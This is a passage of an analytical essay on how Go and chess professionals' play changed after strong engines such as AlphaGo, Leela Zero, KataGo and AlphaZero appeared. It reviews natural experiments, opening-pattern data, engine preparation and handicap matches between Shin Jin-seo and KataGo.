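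Engine preparation lowers the figure further. If a player has studied the first 20 moves of a 30-move game with Stockfish and repeats them, Stockfish will find few errors in two thirds of the game. Those moves reflect real knowledge and count as playing strength, but they reveal little about how the player would handle an unfamiliar position. cynosureChess adds that an engine may give better grades to players who trained with it. The 2018 match might have come out as the most accurate ever if Stockfish 12 had graded it.

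Cmiel gives an example of how an average can hide a decisive mistake. In the 2024 match between Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju, the players' accuracy was about 96% in both game 2 and game 7. Ismail instead measures missed points, where a mistake that turns a winning position into a losing one counts as a full point and one that turns a drawn position into a losing one counts as half a point. The players missed 0.07 points in game 2 and 1.00 in game 7. Accuracy was still high in game 7 because the game was so long that many good moves diluted the error.

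The champions also improved by this measure. Until 1921 players missed more than one point a game on average, and over the first 12 games in 2024 they missed 0.4. But the most accurate match was Garry Kasparov against Anand in 1995, before engines on ordinary computers were as strong as the players. One match is weak evidence, since its players may have chosen safe positions, but it does show that humans could reach this level of accuracy without a superhuman teacher.

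### Younger grandmasters

Grandmaster is the highest title in chess. According to Karpenko (2026), writing for the Russian news site Vesti, a player needs an Elo rating of at least 2500 and three norms. A norm is a performance at a 2600 level or better in a tournament of at least nine rounds against suitably strong opposition.

| Year | Record for the youngest grandmaster | Holder |
|---|---|---|
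| 1958 | 15 years 6 months | Bobby Fischer |
| 1991 | 15 years 4 months | Judit Polgár |
| 2002 | 12 years 7 months | Sergey Karjakin |
| 2021 | 12 years 4 months | Abhimanyu Mishra |

The record fell by two months in the 33 years after Fischer, by almost three years in the next 11, and by about two months in the 19 after that. It may soon fall again. ChessBase's *Second GM norm puts 11-year-old Shogdzhiev on course for historic achievement* (2026) reports that Roman Shogdzhiev of Russia earned his second norm in October and had eight months left to beat Mishra's record.

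This record fell fastest from 1991 to 2002, a period that includes the years when juniors' accuracy jumped. Bilalić and colleagues credit engines, personal computers and the internet together. The record alone would be weak evidence, because it depends on one exceptional child and on how many families try for it. But *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning* reports that the average age of new grandmasters has also fallen.

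These ages measure how fast children learn, not how well the best adults play, so the record could keep falling even if the best players got no stronger.

### Why chess climbed and Go jumped

Some of the contrast comes from how researchers measured the two games. The main Go study graded only the early moves, while the main chess study excluded the opening. Since the clear gains in Go disappeared after about move 50, a Go study that excluded the opening might also have found no jump.

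The chess study's results also include progress from one generation of players to the next, because it chose a new top 20 every year. The Go study removed that progress statistically by fitting a separate constant for each player.

These differences probably don't explain everything, because engines also improved much more abruptly in Go than in chess. Using ratings from a Go study, Bilalić and colleagues put the best Go program before DeepMind's at about 2000, the best human at almost 4000 and AlphaZero at more than 5000. Go players could learn almost nothing from programs until DeepMind's, which could beat any of them. In chess, the best engines were already rated about 3050, compared with 2850 for the best humans, and neural networks added fewer than 30 points.

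Chess engines overtook club players first, then masters, and matched the best players only between 2002 and 2006. A study of chess computers in West Germany and the Soviet Union found that they helped only players weaker than the machines. If that holds generally, players at each level would have begun to benefit in a different year, and the average would have risen slowly even if every individual improved in a burst.

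This account doesn't quite fit the top 20, who began improving in the mid-to-late 1990s, several years before ordinary engines caught up with them. They may have learned from engines that were weaker overall but better at spotting tactics. Or they may have improved because of large game databases and the internet, which reached chess players in the same period. These helped players far from the traditional centres of the game, such as Carlsen, who grew up in Norway, a country with little chess history. Yearly averages can't separate the effect of engines from that of databases and the internet. Go professionals already had both long before AlphaGo, so the new programs are a much better explanation for their improvement after 2016.

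Chess players also had less room to improve. Some of the best have averaged 97% accuracy over a year, which leaves them only three more points to gain. Bilalić and colleagues know of no comparable accuracy figures for Go but expect them to be lower, since Go has far more possible moves. The Go study also covered professionals of all strengths, and the weaker ones probably had more to learn than a top-20 chess player.

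I think the history of the engines is the most important of these explanations, because it accounts for both the sudden change in Go and the lack of one in chess when neural-network engines arrived. A fairer comparison would also grade chess openings, include grandmasters of all strengths and follow each player through a career.

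## Natural experiments and a teaching experiment

Other changes in professional Go around 2017 could have produced the same improvement as the engines. Comparing players who had access to engines with players who didn't gives better evidence of the cause. Researchers can't assign professionals to these groups, but such groups sometimes form without their involvement. If the engines caused the improvement, players with access should improve more than those without, and only after the engines appear.

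### Professionals in the army

South Korean men, including Go professionals, have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military before the age of 29. They spend most of that time confined to base, with short leave every other month and no computer powerful enough for serious study with an engine. They can still play official games, but in at most one tournament a month. Shin and colleagues used this as a natural experiment in their 2021 paper.

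Their data cover 357 Korean professionals and 1,357,523 moves from January 2014 to March 2020. The researchers used official service records to separate players who were serving, and who therefore went at least six months without the programs, from players with full access. For each player and month, they averaged the win probability lost per move over the player's first 50 moves of each game. They fitted a separate model to each group, with a constant for each player and one for each month.

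Among players with access, most of the monthly constants showed no significant change until Leela Zero came out in October 2017, 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. After that, most showed a significant improvement. The soldiers' constants showed no significant change in any month except April 2018. The paper plots the two groups as separate curves and gives the formal estimate of the difference in an online appendix. That estimate supports the same conclusion.

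The comparison makes some rival explanations unlikely. A change in the rules or time limits of Korean tournaments should have affected soldiers too. Lack of practice can't easily explain why soldiers didn't improve after 2017 when everyone else did. Soldiers were presumably as out of practice in 2015 as in 2019, so it would have made them play worse throughout the period.

The soldiers' flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Few professionals are in the army at any one time, and they play rarely. Their monthly figures are therefore noisy, and a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

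Korean professionals study in groups, so soldiers missed their colleagues' discussions as well as losing their engines. The comparison therefore shows that players who kept up with the Go world after 2017 improved, but it can't separate what they learned from programs from what they learned from each other. If the ideas they shared came from engines, AI is still the original cause. But some players may then have improved without ever seeing an engine's reasoning, though Shin and colleagues consider seeing it essential.

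### Leela and Leela Zero

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, put the start of learning from AI eight months earlier, in February 2017. They graded the first 30 moves of each of 24,973 games (749,190 moves) played from 2015 to 2019 by 1,241 professionals from several countries. The *Strategic Management Journal* has since accepted the study.

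The February date refers to the neural-network version of Leela and the October date to Leela Zero, both programs by Gian-Carlo Pascutto. Choi and colleagues describe the February version as far superior to the best professional. That is probably too generous, since on a personal computer it only came close to professional strength. They also write that Leela Zero was the program that had a substantial impact on professionals, and that the Korean national team trained with it.

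Their figures are compatible with either date. Before February 2017, the professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win probability per move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, an improvement of about 30%. This is an average over almost three years, and Choi and colleagues also fitted a model in which the gain can grow every quarter. If the quarters are numbered from the start of 2015, the gain in quarter *t*, beyond a very slow earlier trend, is 0.116*t* − 1.007 percentage points. For some of the quarters after February 2017, that gives:

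| Quarter | *t* | Gain per move (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2017 | 10 | 0.15 |
| July–September 2017 | 11 | 0.27 |
| October–December 2017 (Leela Zero released) | 12 | 0.39 |
| October–December 2018 | 16 | 0.85 |
| October–December 2019 | 20 | 1.31 |

By this estimate, players had made only about a fifth of their final gain before Leela Zero. A straight line can't show exactly when the improvement began, so the model doesn't establish which program started it. The monthly figures for Korean players are better suited to dating the start, and they suggest October. Most likely, a few professionals learned a little from the first Leela, and most of the learning came with Leela Zero and its successors.

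The final gain of 1.3 points is also smaller than the two points that Bilalić and colleagues attributed to this research.

Professionals made fewer and smaller mistakes in the opening. Choi and colleagues count a move as an error if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Errors fell by about a third, from roughly one for every six openings a player played to one for every nine. The largest single drop in a player's chance of winning shrank by 22%, or about 1.4 percentage points.

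These figures all compare one period with another. Nobody has records of which professionals used an engine or for how long, and by 2018 no group of professionals outside the army lacked access to one. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for groups that probably used engines more than others.

### Unequal gains by age and country

They first compared players by age, because younger people tend to adopt new technology sooner and trust algorithms more. They split the players at 27, the median age in February 2017, and used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the older group's improvement from the younger group's to remove the effect of anything that helped both groups equally.

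Before Leela, the two groups had played equally well and followed parallel trends. Afterwards, the younger players improved by 0.20 percentage points per move more than the older ones, with controls for differences between players and between their opponents. When Choi and colleagues split the players into thirds, the youngest third gained 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle third gained 0.25 points more. The older players used engines too, so these differences understate the programs' effect.

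The younger group was not pulling ahead in 2015 and 2016, as it should have been if the cause were only that young players usually improve faster than old ones, with or without engines. A harder objection is that young players may learn any new style faster, including one they pick up from other people. Like the army comparison, this one can't distinguish players who use engines from players who learn from those who do.

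The second comparison is by country. Choi and colleagues argue that Japanese professionals had less exposure to the programs than Chinese and Korean ones. AlphaGo played its famous matches in Seoul and China, not Japan. An expert they interviewed said many Japanese players see Go as an art form and disliked machines intruding on it. Google searches for AlphaGo were also far more common in China and South Korea than in Japan, although the Chinese figure means little because mainland China blocks Google.

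Before Leela, the quality of play was similar in the three countries. Afterwards, Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 percentage points per move more than Japanese players, depending on how the model adjusted for the players and their opponents. The difference disappeared when the researchers reassigned nationalities at random. This makes a statistical fluke unlikely, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the countries. For example, China and South Korea may have had better training groups in those years. The controls listed for this comparison include rank and komi but don't account for younger players improving more, so if Japanese professionals are older on average, part of the country effect may be due to age.

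The best evidence that engines caused these differences is that the players who improved most also began to play more like an engine. After Leela's release, the share of moves that matched Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. The extra rise was 2.5 points for the engine's top three moves and 1.8 points for its top five. Choi and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that players were learning the very best moves. The pattern may be partly arithmetic, because strong players' moves were already more likely to be among the top five, which left less room for an increase. Either way, a better training group would not obviously make players agree more with Leela Zero unless the group was using a similar engine.

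Agreement with an engine is much better evidence about what caused the change than about how much it improved play, because Leela Zero may overrate some of the openings that players copy from it.

### Results against human opponents

Choi and colleagues checked whether the young players also won more. The young players' win rate against older players rose from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjustments for rank and other factors, their chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to older players. Game results don't depend on an engine's evaluation, so they partly address the concern that engines give higher ratings to the moves of players who trained with them.

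The protection is limited. The researchers attribute only about a fifth of the young players' extra wins to the quality of the first 30 moves. Some of the rest may reflect better play later in the game, and some may reflect ordinary ageing, since the groups are fixed by age in 2017. Over the five years of data, a 17-year-old in the younger group was approaching their best years, while many in the older group were moving past theirs.

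The difference between young and old players shrank when the researchers graded more of each game, from 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves to 0.050 over the first 180. If younger players had gained no further advantage after move 30, the average over 180 moves would have been 0.034. The rest of the difference amounts to about 0.02 points per move for moves 31 to 180, which is a tenth of the advantage in the opening and too small to rely on.

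Engines could still have helped with the middle game indirectly, because players who know the opening have more time left for unfamiliar positions. After Leela's release, players spent less time on the first 30 moves and more on moves 60 to 120 in games with recorded thinking times.

The benefit may also depend on the opponent. Play improved most when both players were young, and least when both were older. Choi and colleagues' explanation is that games between two engine users produce positions most like those the players have studied. If so, part of the measured gain would disappear against an opponent who avoids those positions.

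Players at every skill level improved, which is the most useful result for judging the human ceiling. The top tenth cut their losses per move by up to 45% and the bottom fifth by up to 49%, so the gap narrowed. The top tenth of this sample is more than 120 people, so the figures don't show how much the world's best player improved. But they make it unlikely that the average rose only because weaker professionals caught up.

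### Whether the machine must be stronger than its pupil

Strong programs both show players better moves and are always available for a game. To separate these effects, Choi and colleagues looked at a new version of Crazy Stone, an older kind of Go engine, released in 2015. It offered practice at any hour, but its Elo rating was just below 2000, compared with about 3800 for the best humans. Professionals' moves did not improve after its release.

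Choi and colleagues conclude that practice alone was not enough and that players needed a superior teacher. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because professionals had little reason to practise against such a weak program. An engine rated around 3700 would have made the test fairer, but Go programs passed that level too quickly for anyone to run such a test.

In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from a period when chess computers slowly improved from amateur to grandmaster strength. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977. The Soviet Union made no competitive machine, and from 1979 a Western embargo on electronics made it almost impossible to import one. Soviet players therefore had to wait until about 1989 for chess computers.

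If there is an effect, Western Europeans should pull ahead of Soviet players after 1977, and Soviet players should catch up after 1989. Elo ratings can show one group gaining on another if the two groups play each other often enough, and Western and Soviet players did so at international tournaments.

As predicted, ratings in the two regions showed no systematic difference in trend before 1977, Western players had an advantage from then until 1989, and the regions converged afterwards. Access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points on average, which increases the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. The effect looks larger in games between the regions, where access raised a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. That corresponds to roughly 20 to 40 Elo points, depending on whether the extra wins replaced draws or losses.

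These averages include many people who never used a chess computer, because Gaessler and Piezunka know only where each player lived. A 1987 market survey estimated that 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players owned one. Tournament players were probably more likely than other players to buy one, but the effect on those who trained with a computer was presumably larger than the average.

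The evidence from the moves is weaker. Players with access lost 0.36 centipawns less per move by Stockfish's evaluation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement was clearer in games with White, at 0.7 centipawns. That fits how people used the early machines: they usually played White, because the machines always opened the same way when they had White. But the difference between the two colours is not statistically significant either.

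The researchers then compared each player's rating with the rating of the strongest machine on sale that year. Players gained much more if the machine was stronger than they were. In the main model, access to a machine was associated with a gain of about 15 Elo points, and access to a superior machine with about 38 more, with further gains as the machines improved. When the researchers treated the machines as 250 or 500 points stronger than they were, this extra effect shrank and often vanished, as one would expect if the real threshold mattered.

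Gaessler and Piezunka write that only players weaker than the machine benefited. That seems a little too strong, given the 15 points for access alone. A master can still use a machine they beat overall to expose tactical mistakes or to practice an opening as often as they like. It is safer to conclude that a stronger machine helps much more.

The fall of the Iron Curtain is the main difficulty for the regional comparison. Soviet players got computers at about the same time as they got open borders, Western tournaments and Western chess literature, any of which could have helped them catch up. The comparison by machine strength is less exposed to this problem. Its result holds when the model includes a separate constant for each region in each year, which removes the effect of anything that helped all Western players or all Soviet players equally. These constants would not remove the effect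 of something that mainly helped weaker Western players, such as a growing number of tournaments open to amateurs.

Players in countries with few chess events gained more from chess computers, and players with access to the computers entered fewer tournaments. This suggests that the computers replaced human practice partners, who were hard to find. The replacement was imperfect, because an opponent's blunder raised a player's chance of winning by about 32 percentage points without access to the computers and by about 30 with it. Gaessler and Piezunka think that people who train against machines get less practice at spotting human lapses.

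Chess players apparently improved with these early computers without seeing the programs' reasoning. As Choi and colleagues point out, the computers offered a single move, without the list of alternatives and win probabilities that a modern Go engine displays. So seeing the reasoning may help, but playing a strong opponent repeatedly can be enough, at least for people who have few good opponents. Go professionals who had only AlphaGo's game records could neither see its reasoning nor play against it.

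Humans can therefore start to improve before a program is superhuman, which affects the crossing date. But the best players are the last to get a program stronger than they are, so the average player may improve for years before the best players improve much.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In all of these comparisons, researchers had to guess who learned from a program and what they learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead extracted ideas from AlphaZero that seemed to be absent from human chess and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters, including former world champions.

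AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, represented by a vector. For each concept, they searched for the vector with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) that satisfied the conditions defining the concept. Minimising this sum pushes most entries to zero, so the vector holds little besides the concept. The method also uses AlphaZero's search, because many chess ideas are plans that show up only over a sequence of moves.

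Most vectors found in this way would be useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Novelty.** They compared the network's representations of AlphaZero's games with its representations of human games, and kept only concepts with information that was specific to AlphaZero's.
- **Teachability.** They tried to teach each concept to another AI agent that did not know it, and kept the concepts that helped the agent to choose moves.

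They then picked positions that illustrated each surviving concept especially well. In one, most chess players would continue a kingside attack by capturing there with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to the back rank and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. The researchers describe this plan as the only one that keeps the advantage.

The grandmasters chose moves in such positions before and after they saw AlphaZero's choices. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. Their comments showed that they understood and appreciated the plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that humans overlook these ideas because they learn early which principles belong to which kind of position, whereas AlphaZero never learned those associations.

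All four grandmasters improved, but this is weak evidence with so few participants. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by luck in one of every 16 such experiments. There was also no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved because they got used to the task, or because they noticed that the answer was usually a move they would normally reject. They could then have looked for surprising moves without understanding the concept behind them.

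The test also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not tournament results. Its results make it plausible that the very best players can still learn from a superhuman program, which the averages for hundreds of professionals can't show. They don't show how long the improvement lasted or whether any of the four grandmasters became harder to beat. A second group of grandmasters who studied the same positions with human commentary could have shown how much of the improvement came from AlphaZero's ideas.

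## What players changed in openings, preparation and training

Go professionals gave up most of their favourite corner openings soon after strong engines became public in 2017. In chess, engines took over players' preparation gradually. These changes give some indication of whether players memorised particular positions or got better at judging all positions.

### Corner openings in Go

Go games usually begin in the corners, where two edges of the board help a player enclose territory. Over the centuries, players worked out joseki, standard corner exchanges that should leave both sides equally well off. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the study that compared younger and older professionals, also counted joseki in 69,996 professional games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by more than 1,700 players.

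They defined a standard pattern as the first eight moves in one quarter of the board, with the two players alternating. They excluded sequences in which one player moved elsewhere and the other then played twice in a row in that corner. Three quarters of the games contained a standard pattern. The researchers then calculated each pattern's share of all standard patterns played that year.

After the neural-network version of Leela came out in February 2017, the five patterns most common among professionals quickly fell out of use. Only one of the five most common patterns afterwards had been at all common before. The top pattern had almost never appeared before the release, but it soon made up 18.7% of all patterns.

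Some of these patterns may be revivals. The data start in 2003, so a pattern that players tried in the 1930s and then abandoned would look new.

Professionals also concentrated on far fewer patterns:

| | Before 2017 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman Index | about 0.005 | about 0.05 |
| Equally common patterns that would give this index | 200 | 20 |

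Economists use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares, so if *n* patterns were equally common, the index would be 1/*n*. By this measure, professionals went from the equivalent of 200 equally common patterns to 20. A single pattern may account for most of the change, since a share of 18.7% adds 0.035 to the index.

The study has no comparison group, but the shares had been stable for 14 years, so a gradual change of taste is unlikely to explain the shift. It is harder to say which program started it. AlphaGo had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals around New Year 2017, a few weeks before Leela appeared, and anyone could replay them. According to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), players at first thought the program had lost its mind, but after the 60th win they kept praising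 its methods.

### The early 3-3 invasion

An early invasion at the 3-3 point was one of the moves that puzzled players in those games. Black first claims a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. White then plays on the 3-3 point, diagonally closer to the corner. Black blocks on one side. White extends along the other side, underneath Black's stone, and Black extends above. White gets a small, safe territory in the corner, and Black gets a wall of stones facing the centre.

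Players had long known this invasion, but they saved it for later in the game. They traditionally argued that on an empty board, a wall facing the centre is worth more than ten or so points in a corner, so White should wait until other stones have made the wall less useful. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026), a repost of Michelle Kim's *MIT Technology Review* article on Korean professionals, includes among the old principles the idea that invading corners early was a bad trade.

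AlphaGo invaded the corner early and also changed how the sequence ended. In the old version, White pushed and connected along the second line. This secured the corner, but Black's replies repaired the weak points in the wall. AlphaGo usually left this exchange out, so White could attack those weak points later and was free to take the next big point elsewhere.

A player could memorise this sequence in an afternoon. Choosing which side to block on and judging how much the unfinished wall is worth are harder, because both depend on the stones in the neighbouring corners. The popularity of the invasion therefore shows that professionals accepted a new estimate of what walls are worth early in the game, but not how many of them could have explained it.

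The change could be painful for established players. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female players, learned Go from her father, who was also a professional. She told the magazine she needed time to abandon everything she had learned, because the intuition she had built over the years "turned out to be wrong".

### The strongest players changed most

Choi and colleagues ranked the professionals each year and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. Before 2017 the two groups chose about equally varied patterns. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the top group's patterns and 52.6% of the bottom group's. In 2003 the same patterns had made up about 4% and 2.5%.

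The researchers' explanation is that an engine gives no reasons for its moves, so a player needs great skill to see why a new pattern works and how to continue from it. This is plausible and fits the difficulties players report, but the top group may simply study longer or play more often against opponents who have studied the same patterns. How often players use a pattern doesn't show whether they understand it or have learned it by rote.

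The explanation seems weaker in light of the team's earlier study, in which the strongest professionals did not improve their openings by a larger proportion than the weakest. The two studies group players differently, and the best players had fewer mistakes to remove. Still, if adopting the patterns were a good sign of understanding, one would expect the players who adopted them most to have improved more.

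### A day with KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, opens KataGo every morning. The program marks its preferred move with a blue spot, and Shin rearranges the stones to try to work out why it chose that point. Before a match he spends most of his waking hours on this, which he compares to "an ascetic practice". *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts his time with AI at more than ten hours a day.

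Many professionals also play practice games alone against KataGo, according to an interview in Lantz's *Go lives*. Games between humans and AI are mostly casual, and the person often has only a minute for each move.

None of this gives players an explanation in words. Kim Chae-young describes learning from KataGo as "developing a gut feeling" more than thinking each move through. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that even the best players have not worked out the general principles behind the moves they imitate. A gut feeling can still be a skill, and strong players always relied on one that they often struggled to put into words, even before engines. Its value depends largely on whether it is still accurate in positions the player has never studied.

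### How often players choose the engine's move

Korean fans call Shin "Shintelligence" because he plays so much like a program. Griffin cites a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is Korean for Go) in which Shin's moves matched the AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players in the study.

If the study counted whole games, Shin would match the engine on about 40 of the roughly 108 moves a player makes in a game, and an average player would match it on about 31.

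Both rates are lower than in Shin and colleagues' archive of games from 1950 to 2021, where roughly 40% of moves matched KataGo's first choice. That looks odd, because most of those years came before anyone had a strong engine to copy.

The difference probably comes from how each study counted. The archive study graded only the first 60 moves of each game, while the Korean figures probably cover whole games. Late in a game, several moves are often worth exactly the same, so a player can choose a perfect move that isn't the one the engine lists first. The engine and its search time also matter, because a longer search sometimes changes the first choice. The treatment of symmetry can change the result too, since the four 4-4 points are equivalent on an empty board but an engine has to list one of them first. Griffin's article does not give the engine, the search time or the moves counted for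 the Korean study, so its figures are useful mainly for comparing Shin with his colleagues.

The 40% figure also suggests that a move matching KataGo's top-ranked move was not necessarily copied from an engine. Players were choosing such moves decades before KataGo existed, because some moves are forced and others are plainly good. A change in the match rate after 2017 is better evidence of learning from engines than a high rate is.

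Many players told *MIT Technology Review* that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what AI suggests. They probably mean that the moves come from a familiar set of engine openings or are among the engine's top few suggestions. If the Korean figures cover whole games, the moves can't all be the engine's first choice in a typical game. If all 25 of Shin's moves among the first 50 matched, only about 15 of his other 83 would have, which is implausibly low for a phase with many forced replies.

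### Engine preparation in chess

Top chess players often prepare a line for one particular opponent. Before a world championship match each player hires several grandmasters as assistants, called seconds. Their work goes roughly like this:

1. The seconds search a database of the opponent's games for opening positions that the opponent reaches again and again.
2. They leave engines running on those positions, often for hours and on rented servers, and keep every move that the engine scores close to its best.
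3. Among these they look for a move that few people have played and that is hard to answer well. The engine's first choice is often useless for this, because the opponent's team has the same engine and has already studied it.
4. They work out the likely replies and save them in a branching file, which may run past move 20.
5. The player memorises the branches that seem most likely to come up. During the game the player can make these moves almost at once, while the opponent spends time on each reply.

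The second game of the 2023 world championship shows both the appeal and the risk of a surprise. Ding Liren, playing White against Ian Nepomniachtchi, began with a common opening, then on his fourth move pushed a pawn on the edge of the board one square, which grandmasters hardly ever do in that position. The move threatens nothing, but it isn't a serious mistake, and it immediately took the game out of the usual theory. Nepomniachtchi replied sensibly, and soon neither player could rely on preparation. Ding's position got worse, and he lost in 29 moves. In the sixth game he won with the London System, a quiet setup that leads to fewer long forced lines.

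Good preparation can also lead to a position that is hard to play. In the eighth game of the 2018 match, Fabiano Caruana got a promising attack against Magnus Carlsen out of the opening. On move 24 he made a cautious pawn move, though engines rated an immediate attack higher. Carlsen held the draw. All the other regular games were also drawn, and Carlsen won the match in the faster tie-break.

A surprise opening move can win games without reflecting a better understanding of chess. If an engine scores the move a tenth of a pawn below the best one, the player gives up a little accuracy for a better chance against a human who hasn't seen it. That advantage shrinks once the game is in the databases, and it wouldn't exist against an engine, which can calculate a reply on the spot. Learning which openings are sound improves both a player's results against other people and the best human level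 as measured against programs, while preparing surprises improves only the first.

### What Carlsen took from AlphaZero

AlphaZero influenced Carlsen mainly in his style of play. In the games DeepMind published, AlphaZero often advanced the pawn in front of its rook towards the enemy king. A pawn that reaches the sixth row leaves the king fewer squares to move to, and the danger can last into the endgame. AlphaZero also gave up pawns to make its pieces more active, even when it had no immediate way to win the pawns back. Grandmasters already knew both ideas, but they now saw them work in many more positions than they had thought possible. Carlsen and others began to push the rook's pawn more readily.

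This is harder to memorise than a corner sequence because the right moment depends on the whole position. If Carlsen learned to recognise that moment, his judgement improved. His testimony can't prove that he learned it, and his accuracy did not rise. His good results in 2019 also followed months of preparation for the match with Caruana, and he kept using openings from that work, such as the Sveshnikov variation of the Sicilian Defence. It is therefore hard to tell what he gained from AlphaZero and what he gained from ordinary preparation.

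### Copying and understanding

Lee Sedol retired three years after losing to AlphaGo. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art. Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* quotes him asking what a professional is for if the game has a predetermined answer. Ke Jie complained in 2021 that it was tiring and painful to watch the same openings over and over. Lee has been more positive at other times, writing in *8 years later* on Google's blog (Lee, 2024) that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas.

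The pattern counts support the critics' complaint about sameness in corner play, which became much more uniform. The change was fastest among the best players. But by move 21 almost every game as a whole is still unlike any earlier one in the archive, because players combine the same corner sequences in different ways.

The phrase "answer key" also exaggerates what an engine provides. If engines rate many early moves as almost equal, as *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* maintains, they aren't forcing professionals to play the same few patterns. Professionals more likely repeat those patterns because everyone has studied the continuations. A player who chooses an equally good but unfamiliar move has to find the next ten without help, and so does the opponent. A player who trusts their own reading might welcome that.

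Henrik Karlsson guesses instead that AlphaGo's success made players drop weak rules of thumb and notice possibilities they had missed. In support, he writes that 40% of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised and 60% from moves unlike the engine's. He seems to have misread the archive study, in which about 40% of moves matched KataGo's first choice. A matching move loses nothing by definition, in 1960 or in 2020, so matching moves can become more common but can't improve. The remaining moves did get better, but the gain doesn't split 60–40 between the two groups.

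The most serious criticism of training with engines is that players are losing their own judgement. Someone who reviews a game with an engine sees the right move immediately, and it often looks obvious. But recognising a good move is much easier than finding one, so a player can spend years with an engine, feel that they understand its moves, and still struggle to find good moves without it.

For professionals, the available data give this fear little support. Korean professionals' middle-game mistakes were about as large after engines arrived as before, whereas a loss of judgement should have made them larger. The data count equally against the belief that professionals gained a deep new understanding, which should have made the mistakes smaller. But nearly all of those players had learned the game without strong engines, and players who have used them since childhood might turn out differently.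 The data don't include amateurs, who may find it harder to learn from a move they can't explain.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could test players on unfamiliar middle-game positions, without an engine, before and after several months of engine study, and compare them with a group that spent the same number of hours studying human games.

Even if players learn from AI by rote, it can help those who used to lack good teachers. Nam says that for decades promising players trained under the top men, in circles that women found hard to enter, and that women can now study with AI instead. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. Kim Chae-young says she learned from engine reviews how often the top men make mistakes, which removed a psychological barrier.

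These are individual cases, and other causes could explain them. A better test would be whether women's ratings have gained on men's since 2017.

After losing the first game of his handicap series against KataGo in July 2026, Shin said that copying the engine's way of opening had drawn him into fierce fighting, according to *シン・ジンソがKataGoに勝った夜、人間の囲碁はまだ終わっていないのか* (technews, 2026). He thought it mattered more to build the position in his own style.

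## Matches in which the human gets a head start

Shin started that game with two stones on the board and still lost. The results of handicap games like this one measure the gap in strength between humans and engines. If a professional who gets two stones wins about half the games, the engine is about two stones stronger.

In January 2018 Fine Art, a program by the Chinese technology company Tencent, gave two stones to professionals in 34 games and won 30. In July 2026 Shin took two stones against KataGo and won two games out of three. The best humans may have gained on the machines, but these results are weak evidence of that because the conditions differed so much.

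### What two stones are worth

A two-stone game starts as if Black had moved, White had passed and Black had moved again. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed after Shin's series, counts this as a head start of one and a half moves. The half comes from moving first. In an even game, Black is one stone ahead after each Black move and level after each White move, so Black is half a stone ahead on average. Komi of about 7 points compensates White for that half move, so a whole move is worth about 14 points.

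By this rule, two stones should be worth 21 points. Morse puts Shin's lead at the start of his games at 18 or 18.5 points, and 羊城晚报 puts it at about 17, so the rule is only approximate.

The figure also depends on komi. In a handicap game White normally keeps only half a point of komi, to prevent draws, and KataGo played Shin on those terms. If KataGo had kept the full 7.5 points, Shin's lead would have shrunk from about 18.5 points to 11.5, though people would still have called it a two-stone game.

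김 (2026), in *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*, an article for ZDNet Korea, wrongly reports that KataGo received 18.5 points of komi in the last game. That would have cancelled the two stones almost exactly, and Shin would have beaten a superhuman engine from a level start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap, gives 18.5 points as Shin's initial lead. That fits Morse's account, and Shin himself considers an even game unwinnable.

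Organisers can also use komi to set handicaps finer than a whole stone. In Japan the professional and amateur holders of the Honinbo title used to play a match whose handicap moved by a quarter of a stone from year to year. Nihon Ki-in's *Kono Rin wins Tengen title* describes a match in which the amateur got two stones and 6.5 points. During Cho Chikun's ten years as professional champion, the amateurs took three stones in four of the games, and Cho still won one of those. A champion professional was therefore once roughly two stones stronger than a champion amateur.

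### Fine Art in January 2018

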